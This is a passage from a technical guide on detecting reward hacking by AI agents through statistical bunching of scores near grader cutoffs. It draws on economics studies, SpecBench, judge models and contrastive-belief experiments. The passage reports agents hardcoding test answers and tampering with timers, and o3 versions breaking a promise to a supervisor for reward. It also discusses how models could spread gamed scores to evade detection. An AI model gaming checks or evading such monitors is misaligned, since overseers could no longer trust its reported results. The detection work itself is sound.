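With K = 0, both limits are one third. With K = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.375, so honest runs could average 90 out of 240 at the cutoff. The observed 100 is 1.3 standard deviations above that, which is no longer significant. An evaluator should choose K before looking at the result, perhaps based on how sharply the counts bend elsewhere on the scale.

Frandsen applied the test to votes on whether workers would form a union and found manipulation in close elections. The manipulation favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board and unions otherwise. This change of direction makes an innocent explanation less likely, because an ordinary quirk of vote counts would not depend on who ran the board.

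The test can miss gaming when the gamed scores spread over more than one value. If half of the 20 gamed runs score 17 instead of 16, the counts are 60, 90 and 90, and the middle count is only 1.4 standard deviations above a third of the total. Heaping can also cause false positives, because the R code takes the neighbouring values from those that occur in the data. If a judge gives only multiples of 5, the code sensibly compares 65 with 60 and 70. But if the judge also gives a few 64s and 66s, the code compares 65 with those instead, and the heap at 65 looks like massive manipulation.

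Unit tests can also create lumps. If five of the 20 tests depend on the same feature, a program without that feature fails all five, and 15 becomes a common score. With a pass mark of 15, this would look like bunching. No small value of K allows for such a lump, so the evaluator would need to check whether it also appears on the same task without a pass mark.

*Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) suggests that Frandsen's test may be preferable to McCrary's when the score has only a moderate number of distinct values. For scores with many values and some repeats, the standard software, rdpackages' *rddensity*, includes an adjustment for repeated values. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* argues that the number of cases can differ across the cutoff even when the scores behave the same way on both sides, so it rescales each side to the same total and compares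 their shapes. This leaves the analyst fewer choices to make, but if the density of honest speedups slopes through the cutoff, its shape could also differ between the two sides.

### Rounded numbers

Rounding produced the apparent bunching in Cunningham's AI-written papers. Code graders can cause the same problem by saving rounded running times. Suppose the original program takes 10 seconds, the cutoff is a speedup of 2.0, and the log records each new version's time to the nearest second. Every time between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds becomes 5, which gives a speedup of exactly 2.0, although the true speedups run from about 1.8 to 2.2. The next slower entry, 6 seconds, gives 1.67. A histogram of the logged speedups would have a tall spike at the cutoff and nothing just below it.

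Economists have argued over how much of the bunching in published research comes from rounding. In 2020, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes reported evidence of p-hacking and publication bias in economics articles, particularly in studies that use instrumental variables or difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Methods Matter*, corrected the same data for rounding. The evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

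Their correction drops any result whose standard error is too coarsely rounded. They ignore the standard error's decimal point and leading zeros, so 0.037 counts as 37, and keep the result only if this number is at least 37. With that cutoff, a reported z-statistic of exactly 2 can't have come from a true value below 1.96. For example, if the reported coefficient is 0.074 and the standard error is 0.037, the coefficient could have been as low as 0.0735 before rounding and the standard error as high as 0.0375, which gives a z-statistic of 1.96.

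In their online appendix, Kranz and Pütz simulated research with no p-hacking, where half of the results within 0.2 of the threshold should be significant. Rounding raised the average share to 53.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the correct 50% only about a tenth of the time. Dropping the coarsely rounded results corrected both figures, but on the real data it also made the confidence intervals about 25% wider, because fewer results remained.

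An alternative, derounding, keeps more of the data by filling in the missing digits at random, treating every possible value as equally likely. This worked well in the simulation without p-hacking. But when 65% of the results near the threshold were truly significant, the estimate averaged 63.2%, because spreading the results out evenly hid part of the real surplus.

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) replied that Kranz and Pütz had replicated all their results except the "shakiest finding". They accepted that the bunching in difference-in-differences studies was smaller at the 5% threshold after the correction, and noted that it was larger at the 10% threshold.

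Faridani describes the debate as still active and offers a derounding method that adds no random digits. It leaves the coefficient unchanged and reduces the standard error to the smallest value it could have had before rounding, so a coefficient of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.50 gives a ratio of 2.0 / 0.495, or 4.04. The projection test then requires slightly stronger evidence to allow for the remaining error. This test detected distortions in economics articles, including difference-in-differences studies, under all four derounding methods that Faridani tried. Seven other tests detected none after random derounding. Rounding alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the distortions in the difference-in-differences studies, although the evidence for a jump at 5% is weak.

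An evaluator of AI systems can avoid the dispute by saving unrounded scores. If only rounded scores remain, the pass/fail verdicts may help, because a failing verdict on a score that seems to reach the cutoff is a sign of rounding. For example, if the cutoff is a speedup of 2, a run with a true speedup of 1.996 fails but is logged as 2.00.

### Missing and repeated runs

The evaluator's own software can create a jump by treating passes and failures differently. Suppose honest agents pass half the time, and we expect 80 runs in each window beside the cutoff of 2.0. The software treats every failure as a technical fault, so it reruns each failed attempt once and saves only the second result. The window above the cutoff now holds its original 80 runs plus about 40 reruns. The window below holds only about 40 reruns, because the software overwrote the original failures. The z-score is 6.3, twice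 that of the running example.

Deleting failures has a similar effect. If someone deletes a quarter of the failed runs to save space, the count in the lower window falls from 80 to 60, while the count in the upper window stays at 80. Agents that tamper only after failing would leave the same counts if their hacks scored far above the cutoff. Journals that reject non-significant results also remove failures from the published record, which is why selective publication triggered the jump test so reliably in Elliott and colleagues' simulations.

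Filtering is a normal part of training, so scores in saved training data can have a sharp cutoff. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries for a short-video platform, using pairs of better and worse rewrites. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than a set margin, so a histogram of those differences would start abruptly at the margin.

Missing runs usually affect a wider range of scores than gaming near the threshold does. If the software deletes failures at random, there are too few scores across the whole failing range, from 1.0 to 1.99, and no extra pile just above 2.0. The surest check is to compare how many runs were started with how many were saved. To make this possible, the software must number every attempt before anyone knows its score.

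### Length limits

A hard limit on length makes outputs pile up at the limit. If a system stops every response at 1,000 tokens, every response that would have been longer has exactly 1,000. If the grader also requires at most 1,000 tokens, the pile lies on the rewarded side of the threshold with nothing beyond it, even if the rule had no influence on the model.

A pile at the length limit can also be a symptom of reward hacking. Several months into using their query rewriter, Wen and colleagues added one penalty for long rewrites and another for rewrites that the length limit had cut off, after a documented case in which the model gained reward by being wordy. A model that learns to write more will reach the limit more often, so the pile could come from ordinary long answers or from padding.

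The evaluator can check whether each output ended by itself or the system cut it off. If nearly all the outputs at the limit were cut off, the model was not aiming for the limit. To find out whether it was padding, the evaluator has to compare its outputs over time. Wen and colleagues track length and the rate at which rewrites end by themselves, alongside measures of reward. In a pilot, measures of this kind revealed the wordiness when, judging by reward alone, the model would have seemed to be still improving.

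### Stopping when the target is met

An agent that honestly works until its program is twice as fast, then stops, produces the same bunch of scores as one that cheats to reach a 2.0 speedup. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* explains why effort alone wouldn't cause this bunching: people who try to change their score without precise control over it should land on both sides of a cutoff in roughly equal numbers. But a coding agent that can time its program at any moment has fairly precise control, whether it uses that control to improve the code or to tamper with the timer.

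In the running example, all 20 moved runs could be honest and the z-score would still be 3.2. More runs would make the jump clearer but would not show whether reward hacking caused it. Randomising the cutoff would not show this either, because honest agents would follow the target too.

The wording of the task affects how likely this explanation is. An agent told to make a program "at least twice as fast" has finished its job when it reaches a speedup of 2.03. If the instruction is to make the program as fast as possible, an honest agent has less reason to stop there, and scores bunched just past 2.0 are more suspicious. An evaluator has to examine the programs to find out which agents cheated.

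### Testing many graders

An evaluator who tests 100 graders at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if no model games any of them. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, if the tests are independent.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common gaming is. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 graders, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If models game 20 of the graders, the evaluator can expect 16 correct alarms and four false ones. If they game only two, the evaluator can expect 1.6 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about three-quarters of the alarms are false.

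The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level from 5% to 0.05%, which requires a z-score of about 3.5, so the running example, at 3.2, would no longer be significant. With 80 runs expected in each window, reaching 80% power would take about 27 moved runs instead of 18. An approach that loses less power is to treat the first round of alarms as a shortlist and test those graders again on new runs. The chance that any of five false alarms would recur in a second test at the 5% level is only about a quarter. Retesting filters out only alarms due to chance, since heaping or missing runs would also set off the second test.

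The same problem arises when an evaluator tries several bandwidths, window widths or values of K on one grader and reports the most striking result. Choosing these settings in advance prevents this.

### Placebo cutoffs

A placebo cutoff is a score at which nothing changes for the model. The evaluator runs the same test there and expects alarms at about the test's nominal false-alarm rate. If a code grader's cutoff is 2.0, suitable placebos might be 1.5, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.5. Alarms at several of them would mean that the scores are lumpy or that the test handles the slope of their distribution badly, and the alarm at 2.0 would then be weak evidence of reward hacking.

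The placebos need to resemble the real cutoff. For a judge with a pass mark of 65, the useful comparisons are 60, 70 and 75, because a test at 63 would miss the heaps on multiples of 5. Even these can't fully account for a judge that favours 65 over other multiples of 5. The placebos also have to be far enough from the real cutoff that gaming there doesn't affect them. In the running example, a placebo at 1.9 would compare a normal window with the depleted one just below 2.0, and might raise an alarm because of the gaming.

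Placebo cutoffs can reveal heaping, discreteness and some rounding problems, because these usually occur all along the scale. They don't help with missing runs, length limits or honest stopping, because these create a jump only at the real cutoff.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Heaping | Similar piles at other favoured numbers | Try placebo cutoffs at those numbers, and have the judge use another scale |
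| Few possible scores | Uneven counts all along the scale | Use Frandsen's test with K fixed in advance, at the real cutoff and at placebos |
| Rounding | Many scores exactly on the cutoff, some with failing verdicts | Recalculate from unrounded figures |
| Missing or repeated runs | A shortage across all failing scores | Compare the runs started with the runs saved |
| Length limit | A pile exactly at the limit and nothing beyond | See whether the system cut the outputs off, then raise the limit |
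| Honest stopping | None in the histogram | Examine the work, for example with a held-out test |
| Many tests | Scattered alarms that don't recur | Correct the significance level, then retest on new runs |

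## How can an evaluator tell gaming from other bunching?

An evaluator can change the cutoff between runs to see whether it caused the bunching, then examine the work behind each score to see whether the outputs that crossed the cutoff accomplish the task.

### Randomising the cutoff

In the code-optimisation task, the evaluator would give agents the same program to speed up and randomly assign each run to one of four groups. Three groups would each be told a different cutoff (1.8, 2.0 or 2.2), and the fourth would be told none. Everything else would stay the same.

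The table shows invented results for 2,000 runs per group. Many agents in every group switch to the same faster library, which gives a speedup of about 1.85 and adds 20 runs to the window containing that value. In each group with a cutoff, 20 runs also moved from just below it to just above it.

| Speedup | No cutoff | Cutoff 1.8 | Cutoff 2.0 | Cutoff 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.8 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
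| 1.8 to 1.9 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.9 to 2.0 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Let U and L be the counts in the windows just above and just below a cutoff. The estimate compares the group that has the cutoff with the group that has none:

runs moved = [(U − L with the cutoff) − (U − L without it)] / 2

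At 1.8, the estimate is [(120 − 60) − (100 − 80)] / 2, or 20. Without the comparison group it would be 30, because we would count the library's effect as a response to the cutoff. At 2.0, the estimate is also 20. If heaping or some fixed feature of the task had caused the surplus at 2.0, the group with no cutoff would also have about 60 and 100 runs in those windows, and the estimate would be close to zero.

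Accounting for chance variation in the comparison counts lowers the z-score at 2.0 from 3.2 in the running example to 2.2. Combining all three cutoffs, with the other three groups as the comparison for each, gives 60 moved runs and a z-score of 4.6. But groups with different cutoffs are imperfect comparisons, because an agent that stops at 1.8 never reaches 2.05, and agents aiming for 2.2 may leave a gap that extends well below 2.2. The evaluator should therefore check the combined result using only the group with no cutoff as the comparison.

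Deleted or repeated runs cause false alarms even when the evaluator randomises the cutoff, because the jumps they create move with it. The evaluator therefore has to log every attempt and keep crashed runs in their assigned group. The log should also include every timing the agent saw, with a copy of the program that was timed. If an agent kept timing the same program until it got a lucky result, the log would contain a series of timings of that program, ending with the first pass.

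The instructions for the group with no cutoff have to differ from the others by more than a number, and wording can affect results more than the threshold does, as it did in Moon's abstention experiment. The groups with cutoffs of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 differ only in the number, so a surplus that moves with the cutoff is better evidence of gaming than a difference from the group with no cutoff. The evaluator should also look at each cutoff separately, because models can respond erratically. Moon asked the same questions at several thresholds, and on up to 40% of them one model made decisions that can't all come from following the rule consistently, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

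A stated cutoff also can't reveal everything a model learned in training. If training taught a model to aim for 2.0, its scores might bunch there in all four groups, and the subtraction would remove that bunching along with the heaping.

### Evidence from moving thresholds

The evidence for this design comes from economics, and applying it to AI agents is an inference. Economists call the method difference-in-bunching because it subtracts the bunching in a group the threshold doesn't affect.

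*Discretion at the Margin* applies this method to public purchases in Colombia, where small purchases go through a simpler procedure. The threshold depends on which of five budget bands a public body belongs to, and it rises every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers stay the same. There were 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase threshold than expected, equal to 86% of all purchases within 5% below it.

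The bunching followed the threshold closely. The excess just below it was 30.8 times the expected count in one narrow bin. When the researchers used the previous year's threshold instead, the excess was −1.3. Public bodies bunched at their own band's threshold, where the excess averaged 32.4, but not at the thresholds of other bands, where it averaged −0.9.

The estimated excess still depended on the choice of counterfactual. For the two lowest bands, a fitted polynomial gave an excess of 34,223 purchases, while a comparison with public bodies in higher bands gave 41,165. Those bodies were larger, so the researchers had to rescale the bodies' distribution first. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average and remove the need for rescaling.

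Some types of purchase with no value limit also bunched slightly at the threshold, often on the exact figure. The researchers infer that about a tenth of the main effect may arise because the threshold is a familiar number to budget around. An AI agent might likewise stop at 2.0 only because that number appears in its instructions. To measure this, the evaluator could add a group whose instructions include 2.0 but attach no reward to it, for example as the speedup an earlier engineer achieved.

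### Auditing the outputs above the line

A surplus that moves with the cutoff could still come from honest stopping, where the model does legitimate work and stops once it passes. The evaluator therefore has to run held-out tests on the outputs just above the cutoff and compare the results with those for higher-scoring outputs and for outputs with the same scores in the group with no cutoff.

*SpecBench* shows how to build such tests. Its 30 tasks ask agents to write whole systems, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check each required feature separately, and the held-out tests check the same features in combination, so they add no new requirements. The measure of reward hacking is

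gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

In one run, an agent had to write a compiler. The agent stored the expected results for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. An earlier version was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search discarded that version because the lookup table had a higher visible score.

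Most gaps had a less deliberate cause. One database program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones because the agent had written each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking but says it wasn't deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps on average. A large gap just above the cutoff could therefore reflect poor programming in general, so the evaluator also needs to know the gap at higher scores.

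Suppose 22 of the 100 outputs between 2.0 and 2.1 fail a held-out test, while only 8 of the 80 outputs in that range fail when there is no cutoff. *Discretion at the Margin* uses a formula, which it credits to Diamond and Persson's research on teachers' grading, that gives the average result for the cases that moved:

average for moved cases = (total in the band − total expected without the cutoff) / number moved

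Here 78 outputs passed and we would expect 72 to pass without the cutoff, so the pass rate among the 20 moved outputs is (78 − 72) / 20, or 30%. This estimate is very imprecise because both the 6 extra passes and the 20 moved outputs have large margins of error. The estimate of 14 extra failures is more precise, with a standard error of about 5.5.

Some of those 14 programs might have failed the held-out test even if they had stayed below 2.0. The evaluator can allow for this by counting failures on both sides of 2.0. If a tenth of the programs below 2.0 fail in each group, the totals are 28 failures with the cutoff and 16 without it, so the cutoff caused about 12 failures.

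The choice of comparison also matters in the Colombian data. Purchases that moved below a higher threshold, for open tenders, attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, against 7.0 for purchases just above it. But they attracted only 0.2 fewer bidders than ordinary purchases of the same value, which went through the same procedure. Similarly, an evaluator who compared outputs just past the cutoff only with higher-scoring ones could mistake a difference that exists between any two score ranges for an effect of the agents' response to the cutoff.

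Timing noise makes programs just above the pass mark fail a retest more often than programs far above it. If the pass mark is 2.0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, a program with a true speedup of 2.01 has a 31% chance of failing the retest, while a program at 2.50 has almost no chance. The held-out check should therefore measure how far the speedup falls on new inputs with a protected timer, instead of applying the same pass mark again.

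### From a group to a single output

If 20 of the 100 outputs just above the cutoff moved there because of it, an output picked at random from those 100 has a 20% chance of being one that moved. An evaluator who rejected all 100 would reject 80 outputs that the cutoff didn't affect. Some of the 20 may be real improvements, so the chance that a randomly picked output is a hack could be well below 20%.

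Looking only at scores closer to the cutoff helps a little. Suppose 15 of the 20 moved outputs scored between 2.00 and 2.02, where we would expect 16 outputs without the cutoff. An output in that narrower band would have a 15/31, or 48%, chance of having moved.

A held-out test provides evidence about each output. With the numbers above, an output that failed the test has a 64% chance of having moved (14 of 22), and one that passed has an 8% chance (6 of 78). A failing output may just be a bad program, so the evaluator would still have to read its code before accusing the agent of cheating.

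### Other detectors

#### Judge models that read transcripts

An evaluator can also have a second model read each run's transcript and estimate the probability that it contains reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, would rate a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean example about 96% of the time. It was 93% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean examples, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35%.

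The four strongest judges that completed all the tests were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets where agents used tools over many steps. The share of hacks they detected fell by 25 to 28 points. Those datasets also differed from the others in length and types of hacking, so tool use may not explain the whole drop. But these two datasets are the most similar to a coding agent's work.

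A bunching test can make a judge's alarms more reliable by showing which runs to check. Suppose a judge detects 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of honest runs. If 20 of the 2,000 runs are hacks, the judge raises 18 correct alarms and 69 false ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms are correct. If all 20 hacks are among the 100 runs just above the cutoff, and the judge reads only those runs, it raises 18 correct alarms and about 3 false ones. However, checking only those runs would miss any hacks with much higher scores.

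#### How early the reasoning is enough

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, looked for hacks that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Their method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. (One of the datasets in *RH-Detect* is also called TRACE but has no connection with the method.) The method has four steps:

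1. Cut off the model's reasoning at several points, such as after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each point.
3. Average the rewards for these early answers, which gives approximately the area under a curve of reward against reasoning length.
4. Flag the response if this average is higher than the typical value for the same model before reinforcement learning.

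An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at the five points, for a score of 0.24. A model that copied a leaked answer might earn 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, for a score of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on problems with deliberate loopholes, such as a maths problem whose ID number was the correct answer. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In one maths experiment, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a judge model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the equivalent coding experiment, TRACE scored 0.6 and the judge scored below 0.1.

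TRACE might not work well on the hacks that cause bunching. An agent that honestly reaches a speedup of 1.96 and only then tampers with the timer has already done most of its reasoning, so it would not earn the reward early if that reasoning were cut short.

#### Opposite beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed this belief by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who want the opposite, and the second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then shows more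 of the behaviour than the second, the model is reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but in only 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

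The method also distinguished a model that another organisation had trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the copies differed in a harmless choice of coding style. The average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

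Randomising a cutoff likewise varies what the model believes is rewarded while the task stays the same. Training the belief into the model could reveal responses that a stated cutoff misses. An evaluator could train one copy to believe that graders pass programs at 1.8 and another to believe that the cutoff is 2.2, then leave the cutoff out of the instructions.

Højmark and colleagues also faced a version of the honest-stopping problem. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that other parties wanted the same thing. An agent that stops at 2.0 may similarly assume that the user needs no more than that. To separate the two motives, the evaluator could tell the agent that the user wants the fastest possible program but the grader passes anything above 2.0. Bunching at 2.0 would then suggest that the agent was trying to satisfy the grader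 rather than the user. However, a model may recognise such an obvious conflict as a test, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues described the parties' preferences in training documents instead of the prompt.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching with random cutoffs | Exact scores from many similar runs | Hacks far past the cutoff, and which runs are hacks |
| Held-out tests, as in *SpecBench* | New tests of the original requirements | Faults that the new tests don't cover |
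| Judge models, as in Quan and colleagues | A transcript of each run | Hacks in long runs with tools |
| Early answers, as in Wang and colleagues | Written reasoning, and the model from before training | Hacks that take as much reasoning as honest work |
| Opposite beliefs, as in Højmark and colleagues | The ability to train copies of the model | Which runs are hacks, and beliefs that the model fails to recall during the task |

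### Could models learn to avoid a visible bunch?

If developers used a bunching test in training, a model might learn to hide the bunching and keep hacking. Wang and colleagues haven't tested this with their own method, but they think penalising early rewards would teach a model to hack in a way that appears only once its reasoning is complete. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes is rewarded in particular settings.

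Bunching is hard to penalise fairly because it is a property of many runs together. If developers penalised every score between 2.00 and 2.05, they would also punish honest runs and in effect move the cutoff to 2.05. If they penalised a batch of runs for having a surplus there, the model could learn to spread its gamed scores between 2.0 and 3.0, adding only about two runs to each window.

Spreading out the gamed scores would still leave a gap below the cutoff. The window from 1.9 to 2.0 would hold 60 runs, compared with 80 in the group with no cutoff. That difference has a z-score of only 1.7, so detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,500 runs per group, up from about 3,100 when the gamed scores stay close to the cutoff. To fill the gap, the model would also have to raise other failing runs to just below 2.0, which the grader would not reward.

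Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the bunching test out of training and choosing new cutoffs for each evaluation, such as 1.87 or 2.13. They should also keep the held-out tests out of training, because making them visible does not reliably prevent gaming. When *SpecBench* added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The evaluator should also audit a random sample of all passing outputs, because a model that has learned to spread its scores would have few hacks just above the cutoff.
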